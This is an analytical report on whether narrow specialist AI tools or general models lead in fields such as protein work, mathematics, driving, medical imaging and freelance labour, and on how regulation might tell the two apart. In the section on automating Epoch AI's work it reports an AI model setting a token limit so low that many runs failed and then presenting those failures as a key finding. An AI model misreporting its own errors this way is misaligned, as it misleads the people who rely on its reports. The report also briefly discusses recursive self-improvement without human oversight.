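General-purpose models have since begun doing mathematical research. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's open problems each month, some of them decades old, and that Claude had improved a longstanding bound on the Riemann zeta function. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. The main result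 has a proof in Lean.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checking, which made the specialist system AlphaProof strong, is now a normal part of training general models. These models can also read a problem as a mathematician wrote it, draw on results from other areas and decide which intermediate results are worth proving. Such abilities matter little for olympiad problems but may matter a great deal for research problems.

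This history doesn't show that a model specialized in proofs must lose to a general one, because nobody has published a comparison in which both had the same computation, mathematical data and number of attempts. AlphaGeometry remains good evidence that a small network with no general knowledge can excel in one branch of mathematics.

### Programming contests

OpenAI made a closer comparison in programming. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) started with the general model o1 and trained it further on programming with reinforcement learning. They also designed a procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The resulting system, o1-ioi, divided each problem into subtasks, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, grouped programs that behaved alike and picked which to submit.

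Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. The later general model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold, with no procedure designed for the contest. On Codeforces, a site that rates programmers the way chess players are rated, o1 had a rating of 1,673, o1-ioi with its full procedure had 2,214, and o3 had 2,724.

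Specialisation helped, since o1-ioi was far better than the model it came from, but its advantage didn't last against o3, a newer general model. o3 had also learned some of the procedure on its own. It would write a simple but slow program and compare its output with that of a faster one.

But both systems began as general models, and o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1, including on programming problems. The comparison therefore shows that tuning an old model may be a poor investment when a stronger one is about to arrive, but we can't infer from it how well a model trained only on code and mathematics would do with o3's budget. Contest problems are also self-contained, so o3's knowledge of the wider world probably didn't help much.

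### Driving

Waymo's robotaxis are among the most successful AI systems that do only one job. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). The analysis is the company's own, and the result depends on how well the human drivers used for comparison match the places where its cars operate.

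The failures on freeways were different. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Even a person who had never seen that exact scene would probably have understood why the police cars were there. Aguirre concedes this difficulty with driving, where eliminating the last few errors may require broad knowledge.

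Waymo already uses a general model to supply some of that knowledge. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with two main parts. One quickly combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The other, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Waymo trains large versions of these networks and distils them into smaller ones that can run in the car.

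Waymo's driving system is a narrow tool in the sense that its outputs are limited to driving. But its training relied partly on a general model, Gemini, so Waymo's safety record isn't evidence that a network could reach the same standard from driving data alone. It is also unknown how much of that record depends on Gemini.

Waymo has also tried giving the whole task to a general model. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang and colleagues trained Gemini to predict the car's future path, written as text, from camera images. The model did very well on a public planning benchmark, but it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed too much computation to be practical in a car.

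### Medical images and cancer

Medical imaging has more approved AI products than any other part of medicine. By the time of a 2025 study, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 AI devices, 723 of them for radiology, according to DeepTech. Hospitals hold large digital archives in standard formats, and many questions about scans have definite answers, such as whether there is a nodule and where its edges are.

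Authorisation doesn't show that a device helps patients, but some of these tools have done well in trials. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI program rated each mammogram and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

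Oncology researchers now want to combine such images with patients' records, tissue samples and genetic data. ASCO AI in Oncology's *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (2026) summarises a review that argues for doing so. Most of the models it calls "generalist" would count as specialist models in this report, since they cover many tasks within medicine but few outside it.

The evidence in the review is strongest for text. Researchers fine-tuned a language model to extract 31 facts from the records of 10,327 lung-cancer patients. It made errors in 7% of cases, compared with 14.2% for people doing the same work by hand. Doctors' notes vary in wording and contain abbreviations and references to other conditions, so broad language training gives a model an advantage.

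Breadth helped in a more limited way on tissue images. On a benchmark of 31 tasks, models trained on images and other data, such as text, beat models trained on images alone. The best of them, CONCH, had on average a 71% chance of giving a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, compared with 66% for Virchow, an image-only model. Guessing would give 50%. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount, and larger models weren't consistently better.

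No kind of model is yet good at predicting the course of cancer. In the radiology studies, models detected cancer with an accuracy of 80–94%, but their scores for prognosis ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Choosing treatments is harder still, according to DeepTech, because a scan can confirm a tumour, but doctors never see what would have happened to the same patient on a different drug.

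### Data, checking and background knowledge

| Task | Main data | How people check an answer | Background knowledge | Stronger system in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Sequences and coordinates | Against many measured structures | Little | Specialist |
| Protein design | Sequences and coordinates, plus written plans | Laboratory tests over several weeks | Some, mainly for planning | General model running specialists |
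| Research mathematics | Text and formal proofs | By computer, once the proof is formal | A lot | General |
| Contest programming | Text and code | By running the program | Little | General |
| Driving | Cameras, lidar and radar | Over millions of miles | Little, except in rare situations | Specialist, with a general model's help in training |
| Finding disease in images | Scans and tissue slides | By biopsy or follow-up | Little | Specialist |
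| Predicting the course of cancer | Records, images and genes | Over years | A lot | Neither is reliable |

The fields divide most clearly by type of data. General models lead where both the problem and the answer are text, including code, and specialists lead where the main data are coordinates, scans or sensor signals. Contest programming requires little knowledge of the world, yet a general model won, which suggests that the type of data matters more than background knowledge. The general model probably won because its training on most of the public web included a great deal of code and taught it to interpret the question.

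Specialist and general models both benefit when results can be checked quickly, so quick checking explains how far AI has advanced in a field better than it explains which kind of model is ahead. AlphaProof used Lean to check its own proofs and learn from them, and general models later learned from their own outputs through similar checks. Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly.

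Background knowledge is most clearly needed for decisions surrounding the main task and for rare situations. A specialist model can predict a protein's structure, but somebody has to decide which protein matters and what to do if the first designs fail. A self-driving car can follow lanes for years before it meets a police roadblock, where knowing how to follow a lane isn't enough. Developers can add this knowledge by training the specialist with a general model, as Waymo does, or by having a general model operate the specialist, as Anthropic did.

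Any of these leads could change. Within about a year, Claude went from almost no skill at predicting little-studied proteins to beating the open specialist models, apparently because Anthropic added sequences to its training data. Developers could also add coordinates or medical scans. If a general model then overtook AlphaFold, it would have done so by training on the kind of data AlphaFold uses, and a narrow tool could still learn from that data alone.

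## Whether useful work divides into narrow tasks

In those comparisons, somebody had already defined the task, such as analyzing one protein or one mammogram. Paid work often mixes such tasks with reading, writing and decisions that depend on whatever comes up. Narrow tools can do much of this work only if somebody can separate the narrow tasks from the rest.

### One insurance claim

Take a made-up claim for a flooded kitchen. The customer sends the insurer a form, an email and some photographs.

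| Step | What it requires | Could a narrow tool do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy names, dates and amounts from the form | Reading fixed fields | Yes |
| Check that the policy was in force | Looking up a record | Yes, and ordinary software already can |
| Assess the damage in the photographs | Recognising wet floors and swollen cupboards | Mostly |
| Estimate the repair cost | Prices, measurements and past claims | Mostly |
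| Look for signs of fraud | Patterns in past claims | It could give a score, but not investigate |
| Read the email | Open-ended reading | It could sort emails by type |
| Decide whether the policy covers the loss | Applying the policy's wording to the facts | In routine cases |
| Ask for missing information | Open-ended writing | For standard requests |
| Explain a refusal and answer the complaint | Open-ended writing and judgement | No |

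Narrow tools could do most of this for a routine claim. But suppose the email mentions that the house has stood empty since the customer's mother died. The policy may not cover empty houses, the customer may not be the policyholder, and the reply needs some tact. A tool that extracts dates and amounts would miss this detail. The developer could add a check for empty houses, but it wouldn't help with other unusual emails.

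The steps left to people also limit how much time the tools can save. If tools take over a fraction $p$ of the working time and do that part $k$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that tools can't speed up limits the total gain. If a claim takes an hour and tools can do 40 minutes of it instantly, 20 minutes remain, so each employee can handle three times as many claims. A tenfold gain would require tools that cover 90% of the time.

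An insurer could instead divide the work by claim, with narrow tools settling the ordinary claims and people handling the odd ones. The program in the Swedish mammogram trial similarly sent high-risk images to two radiologists. A tool can flag an email as unlike those in its training data without understanding it, though it will miss some odd emails.

Evidence from a real workplace also suggests that jobs can be automated one step at a time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave general models work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs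 couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

Making basic charts separated cleanly from the other tasks. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Fable 5.1 is a general model, so its success doesn't show that a narrow tool could make the charts, but chart-making seems a good candidate for one. The other tasks have been harder to automate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

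### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can do an entire job without help. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200.

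The agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported results for three newer models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds scores from November 2026. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

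| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, but the overall rise is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the rise comes from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety says it strengthened for the later tests.

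These results favour the view that work needs breadth, because a project isn't finished until all its parts are acceptable and fit together. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations of the early agents and found that 35.7% of the products were incomplete and 14.8% were inconsistent. In some architectural projects, the house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. Separate tools that each drew one view would produce the same inconsistency unless something kept track of the whole house.

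But some of the early successes were narrow jobs. Agents matched professionals at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment and at making sound effects for a retro video game. A program that only separates voices could have done the first job if someone had given it the right file, but it would score zero on any other kind of project.

The doubling between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is also hard to interpret, because the overall rate doesn't show whether much of the gain came from one group of skills. It might have, since Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects, hardware and animations, which are common kinds of work in the index.

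The index measures how often AI can replace freelancers, so it doesn't show much about how narrow tools help them. An architect with a better rendering program might finish in 6 hours instead of 12, but the automation rate would still be zero. A fairer test would be to give narrow tools to half of a group of freelancers and compare the hours each half needed. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where open-ended conversation probably matters most.

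Mazeika and colleagues also argue for breadth by considering work that doesn't exist yet. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but they couldn't do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI with general skills might be able to do the new jobs too. This possibility matters a lot for forecasting how many jobs will disappear, but less for somebody who wants good tools, since people can learn new work and developers can build new tools for it.

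### Small models inside agents

An agent breaks a project into many calls to a language model. One call might pick out a date from an email, and the next might put that date into the format a calendar program accepts. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that most of these calls are repetitive and that small specialist models should handle them. The paper counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

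By one estimate, running a model with 7 billion weights costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. A specialized model can also be more reliable for some requests, because the program that receives the answer usually expects one exact format, and a model trained only on that format is less likely to use another.

In their procedure for replacing the large model, the developer records the agent's calls, removes private information, groups similar calls, and picks a small model for each group. Between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded examples are usually enough to fine-tune each model. The developer can also distil the large model's answers into the small one. The developer repeats the process as the work changes.

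Belcak and colleagues estimated how many calls small specialists could take over in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls | What small models would find hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as engineer and tester | 60% | Software architecture, planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations |
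| Cradle | Operates programs through their screens | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

They estimated these figures by judging what each agent does, without testing any replacements. The authors work at Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, and several of their examples are Nvidia's own models and software. Nvidia's interest is mixed. Small models need fewer data-centre chips per call, but cheaper agents could increase the total number of calls, and Nvidia also sells the graphics cards that run small models at home. The authors say the views are their own.

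A later survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), agrees that small models should be the default and large ones a fallback for the hardest cases. It relies on benchmarks and technical reports, which can show that a small model is good at calling tools but not what share of a working agent's calls it could take over. To measure that, someone would have to reroute a real agent's calls to small models and count how many jobs it still finished. Nobody seems to have published a test of the three percentages.

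Even if the estimates are right, they measure the share of calls, which can differ from the share of the work. Suppose an agent makes 100 equally expensive calls and sends 60 of them to a model that costs a twentieth as much. The bill falls by 57%. But if the 60 routine calls are short and make up only a fifth of the original bill, it falls by only 19%. The remaining calls are for planning and debugging, which are the most likely to need breadth.

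Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model will always understand language better. They answer that agents break hard problems into parts so simple that deep understanding is of little use. This is plausible for the parts, but something still has to break the problem down, and they expect large models to keep doing that where a task needs general reasoning.

Small models aren't necessarily narrow, either. Most of the models that Belcak and colleagues list, such as Microsoft's Phi series, are small but general, and one fine-tuned to read invoices may still be able to write a poem. To support the case for narrow tools, a developer would have to show that a model without those extra abilities could handle the same calls.

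### What falling prices do to specialists

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each point in time. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

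Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra while it is the only one offering that level of performance. Other estimates of the general trend are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the figure was 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

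Falling prices for general models seem bad for specialists. A general model that costs 20 times as much as a specialist would reach the specialist's price in about 14 months if its own price fell 13-fold a year, or in about 22 months if it fell 5-fold a year, assuming the specialist's price stayed the same.

But the specialist's price will fall too, because faster chips, better software and better training methods make both kinds of model cheaper. The cheapest model that reaches an old score may also be a small one, in which case Roodman and Bye's trend partly reflects the same improvement in small models that Belcak and colleagues rely on. The specialist could therefore remain 20 times cheaper indefinitely.

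A specialist model saves less money as general models get cheaper. If a general model costs 30 cents a question, a million questions cost \$300,000, and a specialist at a twentieth of the price would save \$285,000. At 0.04 cents a question, the saving is \$380, which wouldn't pay an engineer to collect the examples and fine-tune the model. Specialists therefore keep a useful advantage when the volume of work is enormous, when the task has to run on a phone or in a car, or when no cheap general model can do it yet.

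Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, still costs \$40 per million output tokens, only a fifth less than its predecessor. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth that price. Customers will look for a cheaper model for those tasks, but last year's general model may do them as well as a specialized one would, without any setup.

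These prices don't include the cost of paying someone to check the results. Epoch AI's employees would still have to find and fix the mistakes in work that met 65% of the requirements, and cheaper tokens don't make that faster. A narrow tool that has a higher price but makes fewer errors could cost less overall, because its work would need less correction.

### When narrow tools work together

Enough narrow tools might together form a general system, as Drexler's collection of services would. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* predicts that tools will become key components of general systems that follow instructions, and warns that the same methods would probably make it easy to build dangerous agents too.

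How general a combination of tools is depends on what chooses the next tool. Belcak and colleagues describe two designs. In one, ordinary program code calls the models in an order a developer has fixed. In the other, a language model chooses each step as it goes.

With 20 tools, there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, ways to run five of them in a row, and nearly all are useless. The insurer's developer picks a few that settle flood claims, and the fixed program can do nothing else, even though it contains the same 20 tools. A general model could look for a sequence that suits a task nobody had planned for. Claude did this when it ran specialist protein models, and most of the combined system's breadth came from Claude.

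So a collection of narrow tools doesn't become general just by growing, at least while people write the connections between them. It could become general if one of the services trained a new tool whenever it found a gap, as in Drexler's proposal, because that service would then do the generalising. The objection is also right that narrow tools make any general model more capable. Once one is available, a user can connect it to the insurer's 20 tools without changing them.

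### Competition and the person in the loop

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies will prefer systems that need less human direction. In this essay, a "tool" is a system that only provides information, such as a map program that suggests a route, while people decide and act. Even a very broad system can be a tool in this sense, and a program that only trades shares in microseconds is an agent. The essay is about autonomy, so it bears on breadth only indirectly.

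Part of the argument is economic. Customers want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. People also slow things down. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, even an instantaneous program can only double the speed, by Amdahl's law. In chess, teams of people and programs once beat programs alone, but by about 2007 the people were increasingly losing games through mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square.

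The insurance claim shows how this pressure could lead to breadth. At first, the person's work takes 20 minutes of a 60-minute job. Once tools have cut the other 40 minutes to one, it takes 20 minutes of 21. Better narrow tools therefore make replacing the person more worthwhile. By then the person spends the day on odd emails and disputed refusals, so any replacement must handle nearly anything.

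Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study and how long to compute will learn more from less. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The long reasoning that o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning fits this argument quite well. But a model can decide how long to think about a question and still only answer it. The argument supports giving a system control over its own computation, which is a much smaller step than giving it control over outside resources such as a bank account.

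Gwern's prediction has mostly been right so far. A later discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, concludes that it is coming true, because developers are turning text generators into agents as fast as they can.

The pressure to adopt agents is weaker in some areas, though. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. Removing the person also saves little when another step takes most of the time. For example, one tool in the essay predicts which chemicals might work as drugs. Drug trials take years, so a company gains almost nothing by skipping the afternoon a chemist spends reviewing the predicted candidates.

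Competition can also favour narrow agents. An insurer that settles ordinary claims with narrow tools has already automated that work without buying a general model. A general agent would help only with unusual claims, and the gain would depend on how many there are and how much a wrong decision costs.

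## How rules could tell narrow tools from general models

A law that restricts general models but spares narrow tools needs a test for telling them apart that developers can apply before training and inspectors can check afterwards. Aguirre argues that a government should define anything it prohibits as precisely as possible, whereas institutions can handle unclear cases when the government only manages something. A law could classify a model by the range of tasks it can do, the computation used to train it, or what its developer can show it is unable to do.

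### The range of tasks

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition applies to the model rather than the product around it, so a general-purpose model still counts as one when it is used in a customer-service chatbot. The model's provider has duties under the Act even if it sells the model only as part of a product.

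The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added an indicative test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, and a model with such flexible output can do many different tasks. The Commission's experts examined eight reference models that took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission had first proposed a threshold ten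 times lower, as shown in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick.

The condition about output excludes large scientific tools from the definition. ESMC 6B, the protein model, took about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is over the threshold, but it produces amino-acid sequences rather than language. The guidelines also list weather models as likely to fall outside the definition, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). PYMNTS describes a model that meets the definition, which learned from a broad range of internet text using $10^{24}$ operations.

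The test works less well for a narrow tool whose job is to write. Suppose a developer trains a network with 10 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens of code and nothing else. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times (3 \times 10^{12}) = 1.8 \times 10^{23}.$$

Programs are text, so this model would probably meet both conditions even if it knew nothing about medicine or Roman history. The conditions could also wrongly exclude a general system. A forecasting system may reason across many fields, but if it outputs only probabilities and not text, it would fail the output condition however much computation its developer used.

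The Commission allows exceptions for models that meet the test but lack significant generality, and for models that don't meet it but have enough generality to count. These exceptions could correct both mistakes, but the guidelines don't define "significant generality", as Technology's Legal Edge points out. Without a definition, it's unclear how to classify the forecaster, which does one task if we count kinds of answer and thousands if we count subjects.

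Europe can tolerate this vagueness because the law doesn't ban general models. Providers mainly have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties, such as assessing systemic risks, apply to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. If the definition decided whether a model was legal, companies would have far more reason to contest it in court, where the guidelines aren't binding.

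### The amount of computation

Computation is much easier to measure than generality. Only a few companies make the chips that train large models, and Aguirre proposes building the limits into the hardware. For example, a chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a certain number of operations until it received a new licence.

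Aguirre would start by capping the total computation behind any model's output at $10^{27}$ operations, and the speed at which a model runs at $10^{20}$ operations per second. Developers would have to report anything above $10^{25}$ operations in total or $10^{18}$ per second. The reporting speed is about that of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about 116 days to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

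California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, according to the National Law Review. The next table compares these limits with actual systems.

| Operations in training | System or rule |
|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{20}$ | AlphaFold |
| $10^{23}$ | EU test for a general-purpose model, together with the output condition |
| $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | ESMC 6B |
| $10^{25}$ | EU presumption of systemic risk; Aguirre's reporting threshold |
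| $2 \times 10^{25}$ | GPT-4 |
| Under $10^{26}$ | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
| $10^{26}$ | California's definition of a frontier model |
| $10^{27}$ | Aguirre's cap |

AlphaFold used one five-millionth of the computation Aguirre's cap allows, so the cap does not restrict it. But most of 2026's Claude models, which are among the most general systems anyone has built, also fall below the cap. The figure for Claude comes from Kaplan's December post, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that it includes models that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms and concludes that computation is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

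*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. It adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so later training doesn't add a large uncounted amount of compute. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. If they did, a limit at that level would still have covered the models that matter most to a regulator, at least for now.

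Better algorithms would steadily weaken any fixed cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of language models, a cap that started at $10^{27}$ operations and was meant to hold capability constant would have to be

$$C_t = \frac{10^{27}}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. That is about $10^{25}$ after five years and $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ after nine, which is about what ESMC 6B used. Narrow tools would also become cheaper to train, so the lower cap might still permit a protein model as good as ESMC 6B. But it would prevent developers from using more computation to build a much better one, even though the tool was never the reason for the cap.

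Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and intends a cap on computation mainly as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Liability rules would distinguish more finely between systems. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. Each company involved could be liable for all of the damage, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges.

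Developers would face only ordinary liability if they could show that their system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that they can reliably control it. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would keep its existing regulation without the extra liability. A capable general model that only answers questions could qualify as passive. This rule makes finer distinctions than a cap, but a court would need some way to decide whether a system is narrow.

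### Proof that a model can't do something

A developer seeking the exemption for a coding tool might show that it failed exams in law, medicine and history. Those failures would be weak evidence of inability, because a model can also fail by not answering in the required form. This probably happened with the science questions in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

Even a clean series of failures leaves some doubt. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

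$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failures, an inspector can be reasonably confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, a user who tried 500 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in fields where a program can recognise a correct answer, because the user can then discard the failures automatically. OpenAI's contest system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.

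Longer attempts raise the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that its usual limits on computation during tests had hidden some of what agents could do, and that agents solved harder tasks when it raised those limits. An inspector with a fixed limit could therefore certify that a model lacks a skill that a customer who pays for more computation would find. A forum post on an older model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, warns that outside testers with limited access may also miss dangerous abilities that users eventually find, because users have much more time and can apply later techniques.

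Some tools can avoid most of this testing because of how they are built. AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, so no prompt will make it draft a contract. A coding tool could still produce one, because programs can contain comments and strings of ordinary text. For example, a user could ask for a function that returns a letter to a landlord, which is formally a request for code.

Inspectors would have to find out how easily somebody could add the missing skills to a tool like that. They could train both the tool and a network of the same design with random starting weights on legal text, then compare how much text each needs to reach a given score. If the coding tool needs nearly as much as the new network, its earlier training helped it little in learning law. If it needs only 2% as much, as the language model that had seen very little Rust did to close half of its gap, somebody could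 make the tool less narrow for a small sum.

This comparison is a better test than an exam, but a regulator would still have to choose a percentage as the cutoff. Any tool that reads English requests will learn law faster than a random network, because it doesn't have to learn English first, so a strict cutoff could rule out every tool that takes instructions in ordinary language. Inspectors also couldn't repeat the comparison for every subject. They might test law, medicine and biology but miss an ability to manipulate people, which has no standard exam.

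The result therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Aguirre puts it on the developer, who would have to make a positive case for safety. That protects the public against general models labeled as narrow, but it could be expensive for a small company whose tool really is narrow. Exempting anything below a low computation threshold would spare most of these companies that expense, since a tool like AlphaFold is far below the others in the table.

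### Narrow products from general models

A test of the finished product can miss the general model used to make it. Suppose a laboratory trains a general model with $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, five times Aguirre's cap, and then uses $10^{23}$ operations to distil a tool that only reads contracts. An inspector who examines the tool would find a small, narrow system. The general model would still exist, and the laboratory's staff could use it for other purposes or someone could steal it.

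Aguirre's cap covers the total computation that goes into an output, which could be read to include the teacher's. The contract reader would then count as a system of more than $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations and be illegal. This reading would close the loophole, but it would ban a harmless tool because of how the laboratory made it. It would also require records of where the training data came from, because nobody can tell from the tool's size that a larger model taught it.

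European law places most of the duties on the provider of the general model instead. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original training took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the limit is $10^{25}$. A company that used $10^{22}$ operations to adapt the model to radiology would be far below that limit, and the original provider would keep its duties.

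The rules also cover some models that are never released, because the European Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. A laboratory that kept its general model private and sold only tools distilled from it might fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the laboratory had finished using the general model before it began selling the tools.

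### Sorting the work instead of the models

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose classifying what companies do with their computation in order to limit how much of it goes into improving AI capabilities. "Narrow product development" would not count towards the limit, so a company could keep building products while slowing its frontier research.

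They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, so when in doubt they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Activities that use little computation hardly matter to their scheme. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. If their own definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow products, the one for narrow safety work, or both.

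The product exemption is a little worrying because reinforcement learning on mathematics can also improve a model's programming. A company could honestly describe such training as work on a mathematics tutor and still produce a better general model. The exemption would be safer if it covered only networks trained on data from one field, because improving those can't make a general model more capable unless the developer later combines the two. This narrower exemption wouldn't cover most of today's specialist models, which began as general ones.

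### Narrow systems that are dangerous

Some narrow systems would pass all of these tests and still be dangerous, because a system can do serious harm without broad knowledge. One system might only find security holes in software and write programs that exploit them. Another might design pathogens but, like AlphaFold, be unable to write a letter.

A system that was good only at AI research would also undermine the rule, because a user could have it design the general model that the law forbids. Kaplan wants to control the pace of frontier AI development specifically to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems without human oversight. It is uncertain whether such a system could be narrow. It would need to program, do mathematics and plan experiments, but it might not need to know medicine or law.

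Defenders of narrow tools can reply that governments should regulate these fields directly. Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive. He cites as a partial precedent a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at $10^{23}$, which ESMC 6B would have exceeded.

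A California bill takes this approach to AI research. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can use for recursive self-improvement. Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026. It targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

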